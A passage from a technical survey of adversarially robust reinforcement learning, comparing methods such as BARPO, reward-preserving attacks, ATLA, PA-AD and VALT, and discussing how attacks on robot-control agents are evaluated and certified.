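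The size of the advantage is uncertain. The choice of $\kappa$ matters about as much as the choice of method. On Ant, BARPO's lowest attacked return is 2,825 with $\kappa=1$ but 439 with $\kappa=0.1$. The learned adversaries, which produced most of the lowest returns, attacked only one selected agent per method. Baselines also vary greatly between papers. Andam and colleagues found that WocaR with an SA penalty kept a return of 4,444 on Walker2d, well above BARPO's 2,699 here. Their figure is for the best agent from a search instead of the median of repeated runs, which could explain part of the difference.

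### A different objective, not a soft constraint

BARPO has no setting that adjusts the adversary's strength, although Li and colleagues describe it as doing so. The adversary keeps its hard limit $B(s)$ and incurs no penalty for unlikely observations. The KL divergence compares distributions over actions, not observations, and the adversary tries to increase it. BARPO's adversary may do less damage than the worst-case one, so a high return under it does not guarantee robustness.

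In an ISA-MDP, the optimal policy remains optimal in BARPO because no permitted observation can harm it. This would hold whatever the adversary's goal, so it is no particular reason to choose KL as that goal.

BARPO escapes the two-state trap. Whenever the agent treats the two states differently, the adversary reports the wrong one. The agent's objective is then the ordinary value of the policy with its two responses swapped, and this objective has no trap. Starting from "always B", the agent first learns to choose A when it observes state 1, because the true state is then state 2. Its unperturbed value falls below −1.8 before it learns to choose A on both observations and reaches 1.03.

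The same behaviour fails for the car on the narrow road. When $q\neq1/2$, the KL adversary swaps left and right, so the agent earns $10(1-q)$. The agent's best reply is $q=0$, which always steers the wrong way when the readings are true, so both the unperturbed and the worst-case values are zero. Adding the ordinary objective gives $10q+10\kappa(1-q)$. For any $\kappa$ below 1, the fully fragile policy, $q=1$, maximises this objective, and at $\kappa=1$ all policies tie. The car task violates the ISA-MDP assumption, but a designer may not know whether a real task also violates it.

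BARPO's objective can also jump when two observations tie for the largest KL divergence but lead to different returns, because a tiny change in the policy can then switch the adversary from a harmless observation to a damaging one. The worst-case value has corners at ties but is continuous. The smoother landscapes that Li and colleagues draw for BARPO are schematic, so the returns are better evidence for the method.

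### Attacks that keep the task solvable

A more direct way to avoid impossible training problems is to limit how much an attack can reduce the achievable return. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. A strong perturbation may do little harm on open ground but make the bridge impossible to cross, so a fixed radius is either too small for the open ground or too large for the bridge.

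Let $Q^*$ be the best achievable action value without an attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the worst permitted attack, and $Q^*_\nu$ the best achievable by an agent adapted to attack $\nu$. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

$$Q^*_\nu(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

If the two extremes are 10 and 2 and $\alpha=0.6$, an adapted agent must still be able to earn 6.8.

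The preserved share $\alpha$ also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. Suppose a risky route is worth 10 normally and 2 in the worst case, while a safe one is worth 9 and 6. If the attack leaves exactly the required share, then at $\alpha=0.6$ the risky route is worth 6.8 and the safe one 7.8, so the agent should take the safe one. At $\alpha=0.9$ they are worth 9.2 and 8.7, so it should take the risky one. Schott and colleagues show that if the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, a reward-preserving attack leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The agent can then learn to recover from disturbances but has no reason to avoid dangerous places.

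The guarantee applies to an agent that has adapted to the attack, and the current agent may lose far more. In the car example, an agent can still earn the full reward when left and right are swapped, because it can learn to invert its readings. But the swap reduces the return of an agent that trusts its readings from 10 to zero. For perturbed observations, the definition therefore limits the loss of useful information more than the immediate damage.

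In deep reinforcement learning, the guarantee becomes approximate because the optimal values are unknown. Schott and colleagues replace the optimal agent with a slowly updated copy of the current one and train a critic to predict its return for each attack size. They use a gradient to set the direction of the perturbation and the critic to find the largest acceptable size among 40 candidates. They then draw the actual size from an exponential distribution. About 1% of draws exceed the acceptable size, and the average draw is about a fifth of it.

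Experiments with the method on HalfCheetah used three training runs per setting. Agents trained at a fixed attack size did well mainly at that size. Agents trained on uniformly drawn sizes were robust across a wider range, and training with reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha=0.6$ gave higher returns over most of the range, with and without an attack. These tests used random and one-step gradient attacks, so the agents' returns against a learned adversary could be much lower.

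### Raising the strength gradually

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) changes the adversary's strength over time. The adversary disturbs the robot's motion, and both players see the true state. Each player receives an entropy bonus, which gives the adversary a policy proportional to $e^{-Q/\tau}$. Here $\tau$ is the attack temperature again, and the prior over the adversary's actions is uniform. Training starts at a very high temperature, where the adversary acts at random, and lowers it towards zero.

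The adversary's network takes the temperature as an input, so one network can represent adversaries of every strength. The method, QARL, adjusts the temperature automatically as the agent improves. In simulated walking and navigation tasks, agents trained with QARL performed better and were more robust than agents trained against a full-strength adversary from the start.

At a fixed temperature, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favours better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. As both players' temperatures approach zero, the solution becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The curriculum therefore changes how training approaches the max-min solution but not the solution itself, and it does not guarantee that training will reach it.

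Whether a curriculum avoids a trap depends on where it starts. In the two-state problem, even an adversary that reports states at random removes all information. The agent's value then depends only on its average probability of choosing A, and training that starts with this average below 0.34 leads to "always B". Lowering the temperature afterwards doesn't help. A curriculum that starts with true observations and gradually makes false ones more common would succeed, because ordinary training reaches "always A" first and no adversary can harm that policy.

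Li and colleagues already used a curriculum of this second kind in their robot experiments. They raised the perturbation budget from zero over the first three-quarters of training, but max-min agents still ended with low returns. Raising the budget gradually is evidently not enough when ordinary training produces a fragile policy.

### Mixing average and worst-case returns

A third approach trains for both conditions at once. In *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization*, Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023) consider an adversary that moves the agent to the worst nearby state after each transition. In their grid example, reaching the goal gives a reward of 0 and reaching a trap gives −10. Each value update uses only the worst neighbouring cell, so the goal's high value never spreads across the grid. After 12 training iterations, the agent heads for the trap.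 Mixing the worst-case transitions with ordinary ones lets the high value spread, and the agent learns to reach the goal.

The designer controls the mixture weight, which their algorithm also adjusts during training to raise a lower bound on the worst-case return. For a fixed policy, the first version of this bound is

$$J_{\text{worst}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{average}}-\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_{\text{worst}},P)\big],$$

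where the expectation runs over the dynamics $P$ in the average. In a deterministic environment, ordinary and worst-case transitions may lead to different states every time. The expected distance is then the weight on ordinary dynamics, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is informative only if that weight is below about 1%. Lien and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be vacuous. They derive another for smooth rewards and transitions, but it includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$.

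Mixing transitions at every step differs from taking a weighted sum of two returns. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and an agent earns 1 per step until the adversary attacks, then nothing from that step on. Giving the worst-case return a weight of 10% produces an objective of 90. An adversary that attacks with probability 10% at each step reduces the value to 8.3, because it soon attacks in almost every run.

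In *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Pan, Chen and Lin (2023) study an agent that packs boxes from a conveyor while an adversary can move any visible box to the front of the queue. They train it on the average return plus the worst-case return multiplied by a weight of at most 1. They report better worst-case use of space than with ordinary training, and acceptable average performance.

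A weighted sum does not limit either return separately. As with the total variation penalty, no fixed weight selects a compromise between $q=1$ and $q=1/2$ for the car. Pan and colleagues prove a lower bound on their objective using a mixture of the two dynamics, but the bound's correction term also contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their packing task uses $\gamma=1$, which makes this term undefined. They then replace the resulting constraint with a heuristic one for each state and action, so the trained agent has no numerical guarantee.

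## Training with and without a separately learned adversary

An adversary that plans ahead can steer the agent into a bad state over many steps, while one that considers only the present step can only spoil the next action. To learn to plan, the adversary needs experience to train on. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, collects this experience separately for the adversary. A later method, VALT, derives the adversary from data the agent has already collected.

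### Alternating training

ATLA trains an agent network and an adversary network with PPO, repeating four steps:

1. Freeze the adversary and collect a batch of experience in which the agent acts on false observations.
2. Update the agent to increase its reward.
3. Freeze the agent and collect a new batch, with the agent's reward, sign reversed, as the adversary's reward.
4. Update the adversary.

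The adversary outputs a shift of the true state, which the algorithm clips to stay inside $B(s)$. Each player makes only one update per turn, so neither gets close to a best response before the other updates.

PPO discards each batch after using it, because its estimates apply only to the policy that collected the batch. Each round of ATLA therefore needs two batches instead of one. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 10 million on Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues, who reran the method for comparison in 2025, put the total at 10 million and 20 million steps, respectively.

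Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) reuse experience stored in a replay buffer, so they need fewer environment steps. But old experience can mislead the adversary, because the agent is part of its environment and changes as it learns. While the car on the narrow road steers inward with probability $q=0.9$, swapping its readings cuts its reward to 0.1 per step. If the car then learns to invert its readings, so that $q=0.1$, the same swap gives it 0.9 per step. An adversary that learns from the old records would keep swapping and help the car.

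The agent's records have a similar problem if they contain only false observations, since an observation of "left" means the true state is right under one adversary and left under another. But a record of the true state, the action, the reward and the next true state remains valid whatever either player does, because the environment does not change.

Without memory, ATLA agents had lower returns under the strongest attack than SA-regularised agents on all four robots: 976 against 1,076 on Hopper, 2,213 against 2,908 on Walker2d, 2,170 against 3,028 on HalfCheetah and 33 against 2,511 on Ant. The paper's text reports an advantage for ATLA on Hopper and Walker2d, but its table contradicts this. Since the agent faces a POMDP when the adversary is fixed, Zhang and colleagues also gave it a recurrent network, which can remember past observations. This put ATLA ahead of SA on Hopper and Walker2d,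 and adding the SA penalty as well gave the best result on every robot, including 4,806 on HalfCheetah and 3,765 on Ant. Memory did not help much without adversarial training, and agents trained that way had negative returns under attack on HalfCheetah and Ant.

### Splitting the adversary's task

ATLA's adversary has to choose a value for every coordinate of the observation, 111 of them for Ant and thousands for a video game image. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, which divides this task between a "director" and an "actor". The director uses reinforcement learning to learn in which direction to push the agent's action probabilities. The actor, which does not learn, searches $B(s)$ for the observation that pushes them furthest in that direction. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the director chooses 18 numbers instead of a whole image. PA-AD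 needs access to the agent's network, whereas ATLA's adversary treats the agent as a black box.

The adversary loses nothing by pushing the agent's action probabilities as far as possible in the chosen direction. With later values held fixed, the agent's expected value in a state is linear in these probabilities. The adversary can always show the true state, so the worst observation gives probabilities at least as bad for the agent as the true state does. Moving further in the same direction therefore cannot raise the value. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack lies on this outer boundary, so an ideal director and actor can find a worst adversary. With a neural network, the actor's search is only approximate.

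PA-AD can replace the adversary in ATLA, which gives PA-ATLA. This makes the adversary's problem smaller but keeps the two batches per round.

### One critic for both players

Nakanishi and colleagues remove the second batch. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), learns a critic $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the agent's soft worst-case value when the true state is $s$ and the agent takes action $a$. For a fixed policy, the adversary's value of showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is

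$$Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q(s,a).$$

To see why, suppose the adversary's value in every next state is the negative of the agent's. Once the agent has chosen $a$, the adversary receives $-r$ plus the discounted negative of the agent's next value, which adds up to $-Q(s,a)$. Averaging over the agent's actions gives the formula. When the adversary chooses its best $\nu$, its value in the current state is also the negative of the agent's, because maximising a quantity minus the penalty is the same as minimising its negative plus the penalty. Both players' Bellman operators are contractions with unique fixed points, so the two solutions must be negatives of each other.

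For the car at $q=0.9$ under a hard limit, the worst-case action values are 1.9 for steering inward and 0.9 for steering outward. Showing the wrong side gives the adversary a value of $-(0.1\times1.9+0.9\times0.9)=-1$, and showing the right side gives it $-1.8$, so it shows the wrong side. If the car changes to $q=0.1$, the action values stay the same but the two results change places, so the adversary can switch to showing the right side at once, without any new experience.

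### The VALT updates

VALT adds this adversary to SAC, which keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid optimism. For each stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$, the algorithm draws a false observation $\hat s'$ from the adversary and an action $a'$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s')$. It then moves both critics' estimates for $(s,a)$ towards

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_{j=1,2}Q_j(s',a')-\alpha\ln\pi(a'\mid\hat s')\Big],$$

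where $\alpha$ is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus. The policy sees the false observation, while the critic evaluates the result in the true state. VALT therefore needs true states during training, though not after deployment.

This target omits the divergence penalty $\tau D_f$ used in the theory. With the KL adversary, the practical critic therefore estimates the agent's own return under attack rather than the soft worst-case value, and the players are no longer exactly symmetric.

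The two versions of VALT produce false observations differently:

- VALT-EPS uses the epsilon-worst attack, a mixture of the worst observation and uniform noise. Two gradient steps on the average of the two critics approximate the worst observation, and its weight rises from 0 to 1 during training, which leaves only the hard limit at the end.
- VALT-SOFT trains an adversary network to approximate the KL solution, using stored states and the agent's critics. It resets and retrains this network every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, which made training slightly more stable.

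The policy update holds the adversary fixed and maximises

$$\mathbb E_{s,\ \hat s\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s),\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\Big[\min_jQ_j(s,a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big],$$

with the SA penalty subtracted on most tasks. The adversary's part in this update is essential. When Nakanishi and colleagues trained the policy on true observations but kept the adversary in the critic's target, the unperturbed return on Ant fell from 6,251 to 3 for VALT-EPS and from 3,293 to 993 for VALT-SOFT (all without the SA penalty). They suggest that the critic keeps finding observations the policy has never learned to handle, so its estimates become ever more pessimistic. A SAC version of WocaR, which also leaves the adversary out of the policy update, collapsed on all four robots.

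Removing the adversary from the critic's target instead did less harm. With the SA penalty, it reduced the worst attacked return on Ant from 1,487 to 1,155 for VALT-EPS and from 2,757 to 1,398 for VALT-SOFT.

### Mixing clean and perturbed data

Stored transitions stay valid, but they may come from the wrong places. An agent that always acts on true observations rarely visits the states into which an attack would push it, so the critic has to guess their values. Nakanishi and colleagues varied the share of perturbed behaviour for VALT-SOFT on HalfCheetah, without the SA penalty:

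| Share of perturbed behaviour | Unperturbed return | Worst attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| 50% | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| 100% | 6,100 | 3,329 |

For the main results, VALT-SOFT acted on perturbed observations all the time on HalfCheetah and half the time on the other robots. VALT-EPS used uniform noise when collecting data because a gradient search at every step would be slow.

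On Ant, three of eight training runs ended with poor policies when all behaviour was perturbed from the start, compared with the usual two. Lowering the attack temperature from 1,000 to 4 during training made all eight runs stable and gave a worst attacked return of 3,022, slightly above the 2,908 at a fixed temperature. This suggests that the agent should learn basic competence before training against a strong adversary.

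### Steps and returns

Nakanishi and colleagues trained each method with eight random seeds and attacked the median agent in eight ways. Each cell lists the environment steps in millions, the return without perturbation, and the lowest return under any of the attacks.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO + SA | 5: 5,613 / 2,839 | 5: 3,617 / 1,528 | 5: 4,323 / 281 | 10: 5,543 / 3,196 |
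| ATLA | 10: 5,082 / 3,504 | 10: 3,484 / 1,806 | 10: 3,948 / 2,359 | 20: 5,433 / 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 10: 5,137 / 3,235 | 10: 2,522 / 1,020 | 10: 3,370 / 1,625 | 20: 5,350 / 2,700 |
| SAC | 1: 10,985 / −51 | 0.5: 3,199 / 2,979 | 1.5: 5,866 / 337 | 3: 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC + SA | 1: 6,350 / 2,026 | 0.5: 3,237 / 2,947 | 1.5: 5,840 / 5,180 | 3: 6,790 / 68 |
| SAC + learned adversary | 6: 7,487 / 1,823 | 5.5: 3,359 / 3,198 | 6.5: 3,493 / 1,343 | 13: 6,351 / −354 |
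| VALT-EPS | 1: 6,027 / 4,647 | 0.5: 3,297 / 3,212 | 1.5: 5,901 / 3,442 | 3: 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1: 5,881 / 3,584 | 0.5: 3,228 / 2,986 | 1.5: 5,604 / 4,981 | 3: 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT's clearest success is on HalfCheetah. Under attack, VALT-EPS has more than twice the return of regularised SAC, and their unperturbed returns are similar. Without an attack, both have returns over 40% lower than plain SAC's. On Hopper there is little to gain because plain SAC is already robust. Regularised SAC is better than either version of VALT on Walker2d, and regularised PPO is better on Ant, though it trains for more than three times as many steps. VALT-SOFT's lowest return on Ant comes from an attack that uses the agent's own action values, which PPO agents don't have. Excluding this attack, its lowest return is 3,088, still a little below regularised PPO's.

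In these runs, PA-ATLA beats ATLA only on Ant. Ant has the largest observation of the robots, so making the adversary's problem smaller should help most there.

VALT needs fewer steps than ATLA mostly because it uses SAC. To isolate the effect of a separate adversary, Nakanishi and colleagues also trained SAC agents against an adversary that learned with PPO. The adversary used 5 million extra steps on three of the robots and 10 million on Ant, yet the agents were still less robust than VALT except on Hopper, where the results are close. They attribute VALT's greater robustness to its softer problem, which has an equilibrium that is easier to find. That explanation fits VALT-SOFT better than VALT-EPS, whose adversary is no longer soft by the end of training.

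Computing time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of steps. On HalfCheetah, training took 4.2 hours with plain SAC, 7.7 with regularised SAC, 9.7 with VALT-EPS, 10.1 with VALT-SOFT and 13.5 with the separate adversary.

VALT's advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, for several methods, including both versions of VALT, the table shows results either with or without the SA penalty, whichever was more robust. Removing the penalty from VALT-SOFT on Ant cuts its worst return under attack from 2,757 to 74, while adding the penalty to VALT-EPS on Walker2d cuts its worst return from 3,442 to 323. Second, the ATLA agents did worse here than in the original ATLA paper, where the best version kept returns of 4,806 on HalfCheetah and 3,765 on Ant. Those returns are higher than VALT's, though the attacks were different.

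### What the theorems leave unproved

Nakanishi and colleagues prove two results, each with one player fixed. For a fixed policy, repeated application of the soft worst-case operator converges to a unique value. For a fixed adversary, a new policy that follows the old action values is at least as good as the old one in every state and for every action:

$$Q_\nu^{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_\nu^{\pi}(s,a).$$

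The policy-improvement proof assumes that the new policy can give each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ in every true state $s$. This may be impossible because the agent sees only $\hat s$. For example, if an adversary always reports "left", no memoryless policy can steer the car one way when it is really on the left and the other way when it is on the right. An update that averages over stored states may therefore improve the policy in some states and worsen it in others.

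The theorem also does not imply that the worst-case value improves once the adversary adapts. When the car that steers inward with probability 0.9 learns to invert swapped readings, the adversary switches to unswapped ones, and the car's worst-case value falls from 1 to 0. VALT avoids such jumps by taking small gradient steps and recomputing the adversary during training, but no theorem shows that the combined process converges or reaches an equilibrium.

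### Pessimistic behaviour with a greedy target

VALT's experiments suggest that exposing a critic to attacks is not enough, and Venkatesh and colleagues tested a related idea for Q-learning. They started from Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a set $M$ of true states that are consistent with its past observations and actions. Each new observation $\hat s$ removes states that could not have produced it, and each action moves the remaining states forward through the known dynamics. The agent then takes the action with the best worst case over this set,

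$$a=\arg\max_a\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a).$$

The original method uses this maximin rule both to act and to compute its training target. The new method, PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target), uses it only to collect data under attack. Its training target is the ordinary one,

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and after training the agent simply takes the action with the highest value at the observation it receives. Both methods use the true states $s$ and $s'$ in their updates.

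In theory, PB-GT should add little robustness. With enough data and $\gamma<1$, its tabular values converge to the ordinary $Q^*$, because perturbed data change which states the agent visits but not the equation it solves. An agent that acts greedily on these values can then be fooled as easily as one trained without perturbations.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested each set of learned values with both action rules to separate the effects of training and action choice. Their first test used a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 10, a bomb and a penalty of 1 per step. The adversary could show the agent a neighbouring cell in place of its true position. The table gives mean returns over 500 seeds. "Own attackers" means three adversaries trained against the same action rule. The last column uses each seed's lowest return from 22 tests, 21 with learned adversaries and one with no attack.

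| Learned values | Action rule | No attack | Own attackers | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |

PB-GT with its intended greedy rule does about as badly under attack as ordinary Q-learning. Switching to maximin raises the lowest return on 76% of seeds for PB-GT values and 90% for pessimistic values. However, none of the agents is usefully robust, and PB-GT values do slightly worse with maximin against their own attackers. The maximin rule also fails without an attack, because even unaltered readings leave three or four possible cells and the agent is so cautious that about 70% of episodes run to the 1,000-step limit.

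The evidence for the maximin rule is stronger on a continuous version of the grid. Over five seeds, the rule raised PB-GT's mean return under a matched search attack from −17.0 to 1.9, and that of pessimistic values from −15.4 to 0.8. It barely lowered the return of PB-GT values without an attack. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, ordinary values trained without attacks kept the full score of 500 under random noise with the maximin rule, but scored 291 with the greedy rule. PB-GT with its greedy rule scored only 131.

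The maximin rule has to update and search the set of possible states before every decision, which took 2.3 to 34 times as long as a greedy choice. It also needs a model of the dynamics. Its advantage on CartPole depended on the perturbations being small. With twice the usual budget, its mean score under the worst of nine attacks fell to 140, although the greedy rule scored 11. This test used two seeds.

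## Measuring worst-case value in practice

A return measured under attack is an upper estimate of the worst-case value, because a stronger attack may exist. Testing with weak attacks therefore makes the value gap look smaller than it is. A lower estimate requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted attack can push the value below some level. If $V_{\text{attack}}$ is the value under the best attack found and $V_{\text{cert}}$ is the certified level, then

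$$V_{\text{cert}}\ \le\ V_{\text{worst}}\ \le\ V_{\text{attack}},\qquad V^\pi-V_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ \text{gap}\ \le\ V^\pi-V_{\text{cert}}.$$

The car that steers inward with probability 0.9 has an unperturbed value of 9. An attack that reports a random side lowers the value to 5, so the worst-case gap is at least 4. The span bound limits the gap to 8, so the worst-case value is at least 1. An attack that swaps the two sides lowers the value to 1, which matches this bound, so the gap is exactly 8.

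Tests on simulated robots rarely include a useful lower bound on worst-case value. Without one, they can show that a policy is fragile but not that it is robust. Ranking policies by their return under attack is also unreliable, because the search may have missed a flaw in the policy with the higher return. Proving that one policy has a higher worst-case value than another requires a certified lower bound for the first that exceeds the second's return under attack.

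### The standard attacks

The usual attacks differ in how far ahead they optimise. The last column below gives the returns Nakanishi and colleagues measured under each attack for an undefended PPO agent on HalfCheetah. The agent's return without an attack was 5,917.

| Attack | Choice of false observation | Long-run effects | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Uniform draw from $B(s)$ | Ignored | 5,674 |
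| Action difference (MAD) | Largest change in the action distribution | Ignored | 3,821 |
| Critic-guided | Lowest value according to the agent's critic | Only those the critic predicts | 3,447 |
| Robust Sarsa (RS) | Lowest value according to a critic trained for the attack | Only those the critic predicts | 4,448 |
| SA-RL | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Included | −128 |
| PA-AD | Learned direction, then a search within $B(s)$ | Included | −65 |

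An ordinary critic estimates the later effects of one bad action as if the agent acted normally afterwards. The learned adversaries SA-RL (Zhang et al., 2021) and PA-AD are trained to minimise the return of the whole episode. In this example, they removed all of the return, while the best attack without a learned adversary removed 42%.

Learned adversaries are not always stronger in practice, because their own training can fail. On Walker2d, an SA-RL adversary trained with PPO left an SA-regularised agent with a return of 4,101 out of 4,323, while one trained with SAC left it with 293. On Hopper, the PPO adversary was stronger, leaving a return of 1,528 compared with 3,686 for SAC. Testing with only one algorithm could have missed nearly the whole value gap.

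A simple attack can also beat a learned adversary if it has a good critic. On HalfCheetah, the critic-guided attack lowered the VALT-EPS agent's return to 4,647, compared with 5,216 for the best learned adversary. This agent's critic had learned its values under attack, so those values accounted for later interference.

### A sweep of 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues try to make their upper estimates tighter by training many adversaries for each agent. Their sweep covers 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates and network activations, with three random seeds each:

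| Attack family | Attackers | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 |
| RS | 432 | 172 |
| Total | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Earlier studies used between 30 and 216 attackers, according to the paper. Each PA-AD and SA-RL attacker trains for two million steps, as many as the agent. Together, these attackers need about 3.8 billion steps to test an agent. Testing eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 CPU-hours.

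PA-AD used two-thirds of the computing time but produced the lowest return for only 3 of the 24 agents. RS, which used the least time, did so for 13, and SA-RL for the other 8. These results support using several families of attackers, but they do not show that 2,328 attackers are enough. Plotting the lowest return against the number of attackers tried would help, because the search should continue if the curve is still falling.

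The sweep is the last stage of a selection process. Andam and colleagues first choose agents from a hyperparameter search by their unperturbed returns. They test these against 40 RS attackers and discard the agents that do badly. They then run the full sweep on the rest and report the agent that does best under attack. This process can favour an agent whose weaknesses the attackers failed to find, since such an agent looks the same as a robust one. Attacking the chosen agent again with adversaries that played no part in the selection would give a fairer estimate.

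Taking the lowest average return over many attackers causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose all 2,328 attackers were equally strong and returns varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,333, the figure for one of the Walker2d agents. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, as in this sweep, the lowest average would fall about 150 below the true average by chance. With 20 episodes, it would fall about 1,000 below. Rerunning the apparent worst attacker on new episodes removes this error.

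Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the episodes, which can differ widely from the expected return. If a robot earns 5,000 in 80% of episodes and falls over at once in the rest, its expected return is 4,000 but its interquartile mean is 5,000. The interquartile mean can also be lower than the expected return. For WocaR without the SA penalty on Walker2d, it was 185 with a standard deviation of 1,907. These figures would fit an agent that earned 6,000 in 12% of episodes and 185 in the others, for an expected return of about 900. The interquartile mean is therefore not always an upper estimate of the worst-case value.

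### One defence, three results

Three papers report very different results for SA-regularised PPO on HalfCheetah with the same perturbation budget, $\varepsilon=0.15$. The table compares the figures from Andam and colleagues, Nakanishi and colleagues, and the BARPO experiments of Li and colleagues.

| | Li and colleagues | Nakanishi and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed return | 4,780 | 5,613 | 4,903 |
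| Lowest under RS | 2,727 | 3,313 | 3,796 |
| Lowest under SA-RL | 1,443 | 2,839 | 3,940 |
| Lowest under PA-AD | 1,551 | 3,408 | 3,797 |
| Lowest overall | 1,443 | 2,839 | 3,796 |
| Loss under attack | 70% | 49% | 23% |
| Agent reported | Median of 17 | Median seed | Best from a search |
| Episodes per test | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

The number of attackers alone can't explain this pattern. If the agents were equally robust, the largest sweep should have produced the lowest return, but it produced the highest. Longer training doesn't explain it either, at least not by making agents more robust. Andam and colleagues trained for two million steps and Nakanishi and colleagues for five million, and the longer-trained agent earned more without an attack but lost more under one.

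Selection is the most likely cause of the 2,353 difference between 3,796 and 1,443. Andam and colleagues searched at least 24 combinations of settings with three seeds each, which makes at least 72 agents. If attacked returns were normally distributed across agents with a standard deviation of 1,000, the best of 72 would exceed the median by about 2,400 on average. The true spread may be smaller, but selection could plausibly account for most of the difference.

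It cannot explain why the two median agents differ by 1,396. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, with standard errors of about 153 for Li and colleagues and 334 for Nakanishi and colleagues. The gap may come from differences in how the agents were built, since Nakanishi and colleagues used recurrent networks wherever the original code offered them. The attackers may also differ in strength. Running each paper's attacks on the other's saved agents would separate the two explanations.

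Comparing one method's median with another's maximum is not meaningful, because the median shows what a designer can expect from one training run, while the maximum shows what the method can achieve with a large search and a reliable way to recognise the best agent.

### Certified lower bounds

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* estimates the worst case from below. It certifies the exponential utility of a policy's return,

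$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big)\Big],\qquad \beta<0.$$

Setting $\beta=-1/\tau$ makes $U_\beta$ the soft minimum again, this time over the returns of whole episodes, so a more negative $\beta$ means greater risk aversion. Since $U_\beta$ never exceeds the expected return, a lower bound on $U_\beta$ is also a lower bound on the expected return.

The certificate applies to a smoothed policy, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting. The calculation has four steps:

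1. Run the smoothed policy without an attack and record the returns.
2. Convert the adversary's budget $\varepsilon$ into a limit on how far it can change the distribution of trajectories. For total variation, this is the earlier formula for shifted Gaussian noise, with $\varepsilon$ as the shift.
3. Find the lowest utility of any trajectory distribution within that limit. Duality reduces this to a convex problem with two variables.
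4. Run the policy again on a larger sample, and subtract a margin for sampling error.

The bound holds with 99% confidence. Errors in step 3 can only loosen the bound, because it is valid for any values of the two variables. With 10,000 episodes, the margin in step 4 is 1.6% of the range of the quantity being averaged. The 99% confidence applies to each certificate separately, so the probability that ten certificates are all correct is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

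The bounds can be very loose. For the Lunar Lander task, the paper uses $\sigma=0.05$ and budgets $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes without an attack, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before subtracting the sampling margin, the certified expected return is 0.74 at $\varepsilon=0.02$, 0.52 at 0.05, 0.22 at 0.1 and zero at 0.2. The bound assumes that any change in the trajectory distribution turns successes into failures, even if the agent could recover from a misread observation. The paper plots its certificates without attacking the same policies, so the gap between the certified return and the return under attack is unknown.

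The budget $\varepsilon$ here also covers the whole episode instead of each step. To justify assuming that the adversary spends it all at the start, the paper cites a result by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) for Gaussian smoothing. The larger problem is that the budget is small. In the standard HalfCheetah test, an adversary may change each of 17 coordinates by up to 0.15 at each of 1,000 steps, so the Euclidean length of all the changes together can reach 19.6, far above the largest budget in the paper.

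The certificate depends only on the returns without an attack and on the converted budget. Two policies with the same distribution of returns therefore receive the same certificate, even if one reacts much more strongly to false observations. The paper's main finding is that risk-averse training usually raises the certified bound, especially for large budgets, but a higher bound doesn't show that a policy reacts less to false observations. The effect reverses if training is too cautious. On Lunar Lander, the bound rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$ and fell at $-0.8$.

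The paper explains this with the example of a machine that wears out. A risk-averse agent repairs it earlier, so misjudging its condition is less likely to change the decision. This improves the certificate only because the agent also copes better with the added noise and has fewer bad episodes, since the calculation doesn't include the agent's resistance to an adversary.

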